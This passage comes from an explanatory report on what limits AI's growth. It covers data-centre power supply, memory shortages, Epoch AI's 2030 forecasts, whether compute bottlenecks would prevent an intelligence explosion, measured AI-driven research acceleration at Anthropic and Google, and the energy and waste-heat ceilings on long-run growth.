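These plants will supply less power than their capacity suggests, because turbines break down and need maintenance. If a one-gigawatt data centre buys ten 100-megawatt turbines that each work 95 percent of the time and fail independently, all ten will be working at once only 60 percent of the time. With 15 turbines, the site would be short of power for about 28 minutes a year, and with 16, for about 3. Data centres typically aim for at least 99.999 percent reliability, which allows about 5 minutes a year,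 so this one needs 16 turbines, or 60 percent more capacity than it uses. Spencer and colleagues put the usual excess at 30 to 70 percent. Extra turbines don't protect against a failure of the gas pipeline, which would stop all of them.

The spare turbines make on-site power expensive. If turbines are available 85 percent of the time, the power costs roughly $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial grid customers in Texas and Louisiana. In Europe, where gas costs more, it would cost $190 to $300.

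On-site gas works best as a temporary measure. The largest data centre to have relied mainly on it is in Tennessee. It started with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then scaled them down after getting a 150-megawatt grid connection, with batteries as backup.

### Batteries, flexible demand and nuclear power

AI data centres need batteries partly because their power use changes suddenly. Thousands of chips can start or finish a calculation at the same moment, and one training facility's power use rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A fast-starting gas turbine takes about five minutes to reach full power from a standstill. A battery can respond almost at once and give the turbine time to catch up.

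Spencer and colleagues expect data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of longer-lasting batteries by 2030, up from 5 GW in 2025. Batteries can power a site during the few hours when demand on the grid is highest. But they only store electricity from other sources, and a 1 GW site would need 24 GWh of storage to run for a day on batteries alone.

A data centre can also get connected sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is short of capacity. Some grid operators offer this because they then don't have to build enough capacity to serve it at the busiest times. If the grid is short for 100 hours a year, a data centre that switches off completely for those hours loses just over 1 percent of its computing time, far less than it gains by starting several years earlier.

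People may want AI most when the grid is busiest. Training can pause for an hour, but Heim notes that customer use peaks when people are awake. Companies could send requests to data centres elsewhere if those have spare chips. The grid will also be short of power for more hours as more data centres join it, unless new power lines are built.

Nuclear power won't add much supply before 2030. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centre companies have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small modular reactors, a new type that manufacturers hope to build mostly in factories. Spencer and colleagues expect the first of these projects to start around 2030. Tech companies have signed firmer contracts with existing nuclear plants, but a contract only changes who gets the power unless it leads the owner to extend the plant's life, upgrade it or restart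 it.

### When demand outgrows supply

If the computing capacity of AI chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency 1.35-fold, the power they need will grow about 1.85-fold a year (2.5/1.35), doubling every 14 months.

For a rough starting point, Epoch AI's sales figures imply that manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At an H100's 700 watts each, they would need 9 GW. Newer chips use less power for the same computation, but the rest of the server adds some, so 10 GW is a reasonable round figure. Growing 1.85-fold a year, it becomes:

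| Year | Power needed by AI servers sold that year |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 GW |
| 2026 | 19 GW |
| 2027 | 34 GW |
| 2028 | 63 GW |
| 2029 | 117 GW |
| 2030 | 217 GW |

Memory supply limits chip sales to 25 GW a year until the end of 2027. On this trend, sales would exceed that limit around the beginning of 2027. If the true figure for 2025 was 7 or 14 GW, the date would be about seven months later or earlier, respectively. Based on the chip industry's projections, the IEA expects additions of only around 20 GW a year by 2030, a tenth of the trend's figure for that year.

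Electricity would run short somewhat later. *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects about 90 GW of new data centre capacity for AI by the end of the decade. If the trend continued, the AI servers sold in 2027 and 2028 would use all of it. The IEA also forecasts that global electricity use will grow by about 1,050 TWh a year in 2026 and 2027, equivalent to 120 GW of continuous demand. The AI servers sold in 2029 would need about as much, leaving none of that growth for electric cars, air conditioning or industry. At that point, the total supply of energy would also start to limit AI's growth, unless the world expanded it much faster.

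Electricity supply could grow faster to some extent. According to Infobae, IEA director Fatih Birol expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the previous ten. Much of that will be solar panels, which on average produce well below their rated power. More than doubling the additions over a decade would still be an impressive acceleration for the power industry, but AI's power needs double in little over a year.

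If new AI servers stayed at 25 GW a year and each year's chips did 1.35 times as much computation as the last year's on the same power, annual sales of computing capacity would still double every 2.3 years, instead of every nine months. The 25 GW figure is a limit on the rate of supply, so more memory factories or power stations could raise it.

### Power for a single training run

Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, made a similar calculation for the largest training runs. More efficient chips and longer runs had offset part of the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. With typical values for the past, the growth in power is

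4.5 / (1.35 × 1.5) ≈ 2.2-fold a year

where 1.5 is the high end of the yearly growth in training time. Many runs already last more than 100 days, so the researchers expected this growth to slow to between 10 and 20 percent a year. Replacing 1.5 with 1.15 gives 2.9-fold. From these two rates, they forecast that the largest run in 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 GW. The top of the range is nearly a fifth of the Texas grid's record load, for one model.

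The researchers acknowledge that their forecast extends trends and that they did not check whether anyone can supply the power. The lower end of the forecast is consistent with data centres that companies have already announced. At the upper end, a developer would almost certainly have to split the training run across several sites, which the evidence on infrequent synchronisation suggests is feasible. Splitting the run would reduce the demand on each local grid, but not the total number of chips or amount of power needed.

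### Can rich buyers simply pay more?

Some people think AI companies can easily afford electricity, and they are mostly right. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station. At $45,000 per kilowatt, chips and buildings that last five years cost $9,000 a year. The electricity to run one kilowatt all year costs $530 at $60 per megawatt-hour, or $1,750 at $200. More than tripling the price of power therefore raises the total cost by only 13 percent.

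Burning gas on site at three times the price adds about $6,100 per kilowatt over five years, while leaving a finished data centre idle for one year wastes $9,000 per kilowatt. The $9,000 somewhat overstates the loss, since buildings last longer than chips. Still, a company that can start a year earlier by burning gas on site should usually do so.

High prices also attract supply. Heim expects computing to stay scarce for some time but thinks that "eventually market mechanisms solve it: you raise the price." Memory makers are already building factories. The IEA thinks data centre demand after 2030 could exceed its projection, partly because investments now under way should relieve the bottlenecks.

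But paying more this year mostly changes who gets the equipment. If AI companies outbid everyone else for half of the leading manufacturers' gas turbines, they would get 25 to 30 GW a year, enough to supply about 17 to 20 GW of data centres after allowing for the spare turbines. On the trend in the table, they would need 34 GW in 2027. AI companies can also outbid phone makers for memory, but only until they have bought all the production that factories can convert. In both cases, a new factory would still take at least about two years to open after someone decides to build it.

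Companies also can't always buy the consent of people who live nearby. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects together worth $98 billion. Microsoft has promised to pay for the electricity infrastructure its data centres need, which may reassure people worried about their bills but not those worried about noise or pollution.

The amount buyers can spend is also limited. Spencer and colleagues report that the largest cloud companies and some of their newer competitors planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, 75 percent more than the year before. That would use almost all the cash the large companies' businesses generate. To keep increasing spending at anything like this pace, companies would need money from lenders and investors, who would have to believe that the chips will earn back their cost within a few years.

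## Which limit is likely to bind first?

A shortage of memory chips will probably slow AI's growth first, from around the start of 2027. Shortages of electricity and public text are likely to follow a year or two later, and the latency wall well after that. A shortage of one input doesn't have to stop growth, because developers may be able to use more of another. How far they can do this matters a great deal for AI research, where AI might soon supply plenty of researchers but not the chips to test their ideas.

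### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030 if only one of four limits applied. The last column gives the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale:

| Limit | Estimate behind the range | Largest run, in FLOP | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW for one run | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
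| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | at least 290 to 440 microseconds of delay per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ |

A training run has to stay within all four limits, so the lowest one sets its maximum size. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to bind first and chips second.

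The power estimate starts from the roughly 40 GW that all American data centres could draw in 2024. Growth of 15 percent a year would bring this to about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and use 80 percent of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run. Because growth rates and existing capacity are uncertain, the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW.

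A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW. The run would be 5,000 times larger than the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 MW. Epoch AI expected power to grow only about 200-fold, because chips would become four times as efficient, shorter number formats would double that gain, and runs would last three times as long.

The chip estimate assumed that production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with manufacturers' plans for packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In the middle case, one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

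The data range is the widest because it depends on how much images and video add. To illustrate the high end, Epoch AI combined 2 quadrillion tokens of text with 4 quadrillion of images and video. It assumed that this stock would double by 2030, and that developers would discard 80 percent of it and train on the rest ten times. Usable public text alone would be enough for only about a quarter of the forecast run. Epoch AI excluded synthetic data from the range.

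### How the forecast looks in late 2026

When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, training runs were ahead of the pace needed to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so reaching that level would require threefold growth a year, less than the fourfold trend when Epoch AI made its forecast. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4, the largest run in December 2026 would use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers haven't published enough to show whether any run has been that large.

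One cost estimate suggests smaller training runs. Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* quotes an analyst's estimate that training a model like Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google abandoned in 2026, can cost as much as $400 million. That would buy less than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 2024 rental prices, or perhaps 7 × 10²⁶ with newer chips, which is not much more than Grok 4 used. Google probably pays less to use its own chips than it would to rent them, so the actual compute could be several times higher.

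Chip production has exceeded the forecast. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so the world would need about 100 million if one developer could get a fifth of them. Manufacturers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million before the end of 2027. It would still do so if memory shortages limited new servers to 25 GW that year.

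Power has grown faster than expected too. AI servers sold worldwide in 2025 and 2026 need about 29 GW, close to what Epoch AI expected all American AI data centres to have in 2030. But the forecast underestimated waiting times. It assumed developers could build gas plants in under two years and get transformers within two, but buyers of turbines and large transformers now usually wait longer.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, gave a more confident forecast. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times as much training compute as the leading models of 2025, or about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP starting from Grok 4. It found no single compelling reason for the trends to stop before then. According to the report, the most likely causes of a change were investors losing confidence, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI taking over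 much of AI research.

That projection requires one run to use a much larger share of the world's AI chips. A leading run in 2025 used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. Epoch AI expected that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years. A run 1,000 times larger would then use 39 percent of the world's AI chips, or 13 percent if it lasted three times as long. The lower figure seems plausible for the richest developer, but at 39 percent, one company would need nearly half the world's AI chips just to train one model and run its existing services.

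Capacity has so far grown faster than Epoch AI projected, with the world's stock of AI chips tripling in 2025. This growth reduces the required share but brings the memory shortage closer. In 2024, Epoch AI correctly identified high-bandwidth memory as one of the two main obstacles to making more chips. By January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said that memory shortages were limiting how fast AI could grow, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. Epoch AI therefore seems to have been wrong that power would bind before chips, although the two limits are close enough that a few large chip factories or cancelled power projects could reverse the order again.

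### Is one limit enough to stop growth?

Taking the lowest of four limits assumes that no input can replace another. This is nearly true of chips and electricity in a finished data centre, because chips cannot run without power. It is less true of data and computation, since a developer short of text can use more computation to generate it.

Economists describe the possibilities between these extremes with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

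Y = (aX^ρ + (1 − a)Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, X and Z are the two inputs, and a is the weight on X. The exponent ρ is at most 1 and shows how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose that the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and X rises to 100 while Z stays the same. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into the square root of X times Z, so output rises tenfold. At ρ = −1,

Y = 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1) ≈ 1.98

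and output only about doubles. The table includes two other values of ρ and a much larger increase in X. It also gives the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, firms use about σ percent more of it relative to the other.

| ρ | σ | Output if X rises 100-fold | Output if X rises 10,000-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
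| Close to 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

A single fixed input therefore stops growth only if ρ is below 0. If ρ is 0 and X doubles every year, Y doubles every two years for as long as X can keep growing. If ρ is negative and Z grows slowly, output growth eventually slows to Z's rate.

### The argument that experiments will hold back AI research

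AI research needs both thinking and computing power. Researchers usually test a new training method by training a model with it, and many methods that help small models don't help large ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that once AI can do all of this research, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold. If the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, each researcher would have a hundredth as many. At ρ = −1, where ρ measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, 100 times as many researchers would barely double the research done.

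This is an objection to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without extra chips. The usual reply is that more thinking lets researchers learn more from each experiment. They can discard bad ideas before testing them, design experiments more carefully, and use small models to learn what will work in large ones.

Some improvements need hardly any experiments. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, made one key component of Gemini 23 percent faster, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. Engineers can time such a component without training a model. The gain also illustrates the sceptics' point, because *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts AlphaEvolve's saving in total training time at only 1 percent.

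Whitfill and Wu worked out what an explosion would take. Their equation for the quality of algorithms, A, resembles Jones's equation for research but adds computing power:

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

where K is the computing power for experiments, L is the number of researchers, human or AI, and F is a production function like the one above. θ is a constant, λ allows for duplicated work, and φ is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows along with A.

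If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed computing power caps F, and an explosion requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off the explosion without AI.

Their model also weakens the reply about small experiments. If researchers can learn from models a thousandth of full size, they can run 1,000 times as many tests. But this is a one-time gain, like a single delivery of extra chips, and doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models.

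*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a more optimistic assumption for research in general. It sets σ to 1 and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of American spending on research and development. A 100-fold increase in thinking would then raise research effort about 25-fold. But that share reflects today's mix of people and equipment, and may not hold when thinking is 100 times as plentiful.

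### What the estimates say

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over this period while researchers' pay rose. The companies shifted heavily towards computing, as would be expected if computing and researchers are good substitutes, and the estimate was 2.58.

But the models also grew, so an experiment at nearly full size took more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, each one had become more expensive relative to a researcher, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

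Neither estimate is very reliable. Both come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The same assumption puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which leaves little variation for prices to explain. The first equation avoids this problem but leaves out the growth in model size, which is the sceptics' main point.

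Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks at a different bottleneck, the research tasks that AI can't yet do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, and on 90 percent of them, about 370-fold. An intelligence explosion requires AI both to take on new tasks fast enough and to need less computing power for the tasks it already does.

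Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns, where a return above 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research yields more than enough progress to produce the next doubling. Based on recent trends, the return is 3.45 for new tasks, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of all simulations, in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 percent mostly reflects ignorance of the true rate. The simulations also leave out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which would presumably lower the percentage.

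### What has happened inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, though METR considered that share very uncertain. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D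 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. With equal weights and ρ = −1, a 12-fold increase in thinking would raise research output 1.85-fold, which is close to the measured 1.9-fold, but the match is probably a coincidence. METR regarded the employees' answers as very weak evidence, and if their true gain were 3.6-fold, a ρ close to 0 would fit equally well.

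A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that coding agents can partly substitute for computing power. The median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. If each unit of progress required a fixed number of experiments, running 30 percent fewer would cut progress by 30 percent, however good the agents were. But the question was hypothetical, and coding agents may also save computing power by catching mistakes before an experiment starts.

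Neither company provides a test of research with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling every year while METR measured the acceleration, so its researchers probably had more computing power for experiments as well as more help from AI.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an iXBT article, gives the details. AI wrote over 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed a person's input. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 percent increase in pace wasn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more investment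 and computing power.

Google's leaders described the same period differently. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors). Later that month its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google was still "pretty far from the end state of RSI", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Pichai also told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Google's cloud business was giving up revenue to free chips for its most advanced models (Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*). This fits the report's explanation for Argon and suggests Google would gain a lot from more chips.

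Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis in August, credited recursive self-improvement at the end of November for faster releases and better performance. According to Xataka, he also credited investments from six or seven months earlier and said there had been no sudden change.

These statements can both be true. AI can save researchers a lot of time without making the whole company measurably faster, and Google released further models after the October report. About six months of test scores also can't rule out a 30 percent acceleration, the bottom of METR's 1.3- to 3-fold range for Anthropic. Google had a motive for both accounts. The October report supported its judgement that the risk from AI speeding up AI research was still low, and Kavukcuoglu was speaking to a newspaper while investors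 worried about Alphabet's plan to spend $205 billion in 2026. Only the October report includes measurements.

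## How much growth do the limits leave in the long run?

Shortages of chips or power lines can be fixed by building more, so over decades it is physics that limits how far AI can grow. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short note, estimates that AI has room to grow by about 23 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) with the energy available on Earth, and 32 with the Sun's whole output. At its recent pace, AI would use up that room within a few decades. The energy part of the estimate rests on well-known physics, but the software part is mostly guesswork. Waste heat would make the Earth dangerously hot after about nine doublings of human energy use, and the speed of light would stop exponential growth soon after it reached other stars.

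### Adding up the orders of magnitude

Forethought measures progress in effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold without a single new chip. Over any fixed period,

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP/J × energy used

Gains in the three factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up. The table also shows how long each factor would take to reach its ceiling at its recent rate of growth:

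| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Doublings | Recent growth per year | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 40 | 3.2-fold | 24 |
| Better chips | 6 | 20 | 1.35-fold | 46 |
| More chips, on Earth's energy | 5 | 17 | 1.85-fold | 19 |
| More chips, on the Sun's whole output | 9 more | 30 more | 1.85-fold | 34 more |

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that effective compute for training has grown about tenfold a year and attribute half of that progress to software. Half of an order of magnitude is a factor of 3.2, so we use that as the yearly software growth rate. Multiplying it by the growth rates for chip efficiency and for the power that new AI servers need gives about eightfold growth a year.

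Growth would slow in stages because the factors wouldn't all reach their ceilings at once. At these rates, AI would run out of energy on Earth after 19 years and of software improvements after 24. Chips would keep improving for another two decades, but during that time effective compute would double only every 28 months.

The totals take the following times at different overall rates. The nine-month doubling time is the one that Epoch AI found for chip sales.

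| What improves | Orders of magnitude | Years at tenfold a year | Years, doubling every 9 months | Years, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 12 | 12 | 30 | 80 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 18 | 45 | 120 |
| Also chip production, on Earth | 23 | 23 | 57 | 153 |
| Also chip production, whole Sun | 32 | 32 | 80 | 213 |

Forethought calls this a rough research note and is "less confident in its methods and conclusions" than in its other work. The estimate leaves out regulation and other human constraints. Progress could also slow long before it reaches the ceilings, because each further gain is harder to achieve.

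### Chips and the energy to run them

For chips, Forethought starts from an efficiency of about 10¹³ FLOP/J, close to what Nvidia's Blackwell achieves with 4-bit numbers. Of the six orders of magnitude of possible improvement, two could come from today's kind of chip, and the other four assume chips that reach Landauer's limit. That assumption is optimistic, since an ordinary switch needs about 60 times the limit's energy to work reliably. Unless a machine recovers that energy, the possible improvement falls to between four and five orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could in principle allow more than six.

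Even a chip at Landauer's limit has to get rid of its heat. A reader's comment under *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about waste heat, cites a 2003 calculation that switches using the least possible energy, packed as closely as physics allows, would give off 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre, about a thousand times as much as the surface of the Sun. Designers would have to space the switches out or run them far more slowly, so such chips could be very efficient but not very compact.

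Forethought bases its limit on chip production on how much energy AI could use. Data centres used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI used 10 to 20 percent of that, so AI's share was 0.1 to 0.3 percent. (Nachtrieb and Smith give 1.5 percent for AI in 2024, but their chart covers all data centres.) Forethought supposes that AI's share could rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000. Together, these would increase AI's energy use 300,000-fold, or a little over five orders of magnitude.

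Some of this growth has already happened. The AI servers sold in 2025 and 2026 would use about 0.9 percent of the world's electricity if they ran at full power all year, so AI's share can now rise only 11- to 33-fold before it reaches Forethought's range.

The 3,000-fold increase in energy also looks high for solar panels on land. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has written a series on how fast an automated economy could grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that thin, light panels covering all the land on Earth would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, 300 times the 20 terawatts that people now use from all sources. Known tin reserves would run short at about a sixth of that output unless engineers found a substitute. With both corrections, Earth's energy leaves room for roughly four orders of magnitude of growth instead of five.

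### The software figure

Forethought derives the 12 orders of magnitude from how people learn. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years, which is about a billion seconds. Forethought expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 would be as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, a person would learn with 100,000 times (five orders of magnitude) less computation than GPT-6.

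The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend only a small part of their lives studying, often from poor material. Evolution found the brain's methods by blind search, under limits such as the body's energy supply, and people have to share what they know through language. Forethought estimates that overcoming these shortcomings would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, bringing the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

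Each step is uncertain. The figure for the brain comes from a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and his plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*. If the central figure is in the middle of that range, the gap between GPT-6 and a person could be from three to seven orders of magnitude.

The figure of 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6 was probably too high. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026 without publishing its training compute, but 10²⁹ FLOP would have required about 10 million H100-equivalents, half of all those sold by the end of 2025. Davidson and Houlden use 10²⁸ FLOP for an AI able to do all AI research, which leaves room for four orders of magnitude of efficiency gains before AI matches human learning.

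Estimates of how far software could surpass the brain have the least evidence behind them. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said these estimates came from interviewing various people about how software could do this and asking them to guess the gains. The paper's range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research, and Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider.

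A training efficiency gain of 12 orders of magnitude can't apply to everything a model learns. It would cut the training compute of Forethought's imagined GPT-6 from 10²⁹ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 could do in under a minute. At the ordinary ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 29 million parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 13 megabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks needs about 7 billion parameters, 240 times as many. A different way of training might fill a larger model with less compute, but no software can fit that many unrelated facts into 13 megabytes. The estimate is more believable for skills such as reasoning, in a model that looks up its facts.

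The true figure could also be higher than 12, because for some problems the gain from a better method grows with the size of the problem. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method takes about 20 million, or 25,000 times fewer. For a billion names, the good method takes about 17 million times fewer. If learning has shortcuts like this, the room for better software depends on how hard the task is, so a single number can't describe it.

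### How far energy use could grow

The energy ceilings are much easier to calculate. The Earth intercepts 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year, and people use 633. Using all of that sunlight would allow energy use to grow to about 8,600 times its present level, or 13 doublings. The Sun's total output is about 2.2 billion times what the Earth intercepts, which allows another 31 doublings, for a total of 44.

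A planet can overheat before it runs out of energy. The table gives two thresholds for waste heat, whose calculation follows, and shows when energy use would reach each ceiling:

| Ceiling | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings | Years at 2.3% a year | Years at 15% a year | Years, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 °C | 500 | 9 | 270 | 41 | 9 |
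| Waste heat raises the average temperature to 330 K (57 °C) | 4,300 | 12 | 360 | 56 | 12 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 | 13 | 390 | 60 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 44 | 1,330 | 204 | 44 |

The 2.3 percent rate comes from *Limits to economic growth*, by the physicist Murphy. It equals a factor of ten per century and roughly matches the growth of world energy use over the past century. Murphy extrapolates it to illustrate how absurd such growth becomes, not to forecast it. Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15 percent rate from AI, and applying it to all human energy use is just as artificial.

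### Why heat becomes a problem before sunlight runs out

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If it comes from coal, uranium or fusion, it is heat that the Earth's surface wouldn't otherwise have had to shed. The planet can lose it only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, describe the balance with the equation

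S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the 30 percent that the Earth reflects. The division by 4 spreads the light over the whole globe. Q is waste heat per square metre, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant of nature, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. The absorbed sunlight comes to 238 watts per square metre, so with today's average temperature of 288 K,

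T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, which has almost no effect on the climate. Greenhouse gases trap about 2.7 watts per square metre. To warm the planet by 6 °C, waste heat would have to reach about 20 watts per square metre, which is 500 times today's level but only 6 percent of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. Balbi and Lingam chose this threshold because one modelling study found that a rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At around 330 K (57 °C), a planet can enter a moist greenhouse state, in which it may lose much of its water.

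The model treats the whole Earth as one point, but it roughly matches detailed climate simulations. For waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre, it predicts 0.36 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in the simulations. It leaves out changes in the atmosphere that could add to the warming, so the real thresholds may be closer than it predicts.

Nachtrieb and Smith define the limit as the boiling point of water and find that energy use growing at 15 percent a year would heat the Earth to that temperature in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* objects that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before then. Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation also starts from 255 K, the temperature of an Earth without a greenhouse effect. Starting from 288 K would halve the heat needed but bring the date forward by less than five years.

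Solar power on Earth adds less heat than fusion in principle, because most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have turned into heat anyway. The extra heat comes only from light that the ground and clouds would have reflected. With perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels, every joule of electricity adds 0.3 joules of heat, so the 6 °C threshold rises from 500 to about 1,700 times present energy use. But a panel that converts a quarter of the light needs four times the area, which cancels the advantage in this simple model. Solar energy collected in space and beamed down adds as much heat as fusion, because all of it is extra.

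Forethought's 3,000-fold increase in energy would therefore warm the Earth by about 10 °C even with perfect solar panels. Keeping warming below 6 °C would reduce that increase only slightly on a logarithmic scale, by less than one doubling with perfect panels and fewer than three with fusion.

Economists disagree about whether growth would ever push energy use this high. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) combines simple economic and climate models and finds that, across plausible assumptions, waste heat either never limits the economy or does so within a few hundred years. The result depends heavily on how fast productivity rises. In the model of *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* (2025), growth continues only if people deal with the heat, for example by moving the machines that produce it off the planet.

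### Data centres in orbit

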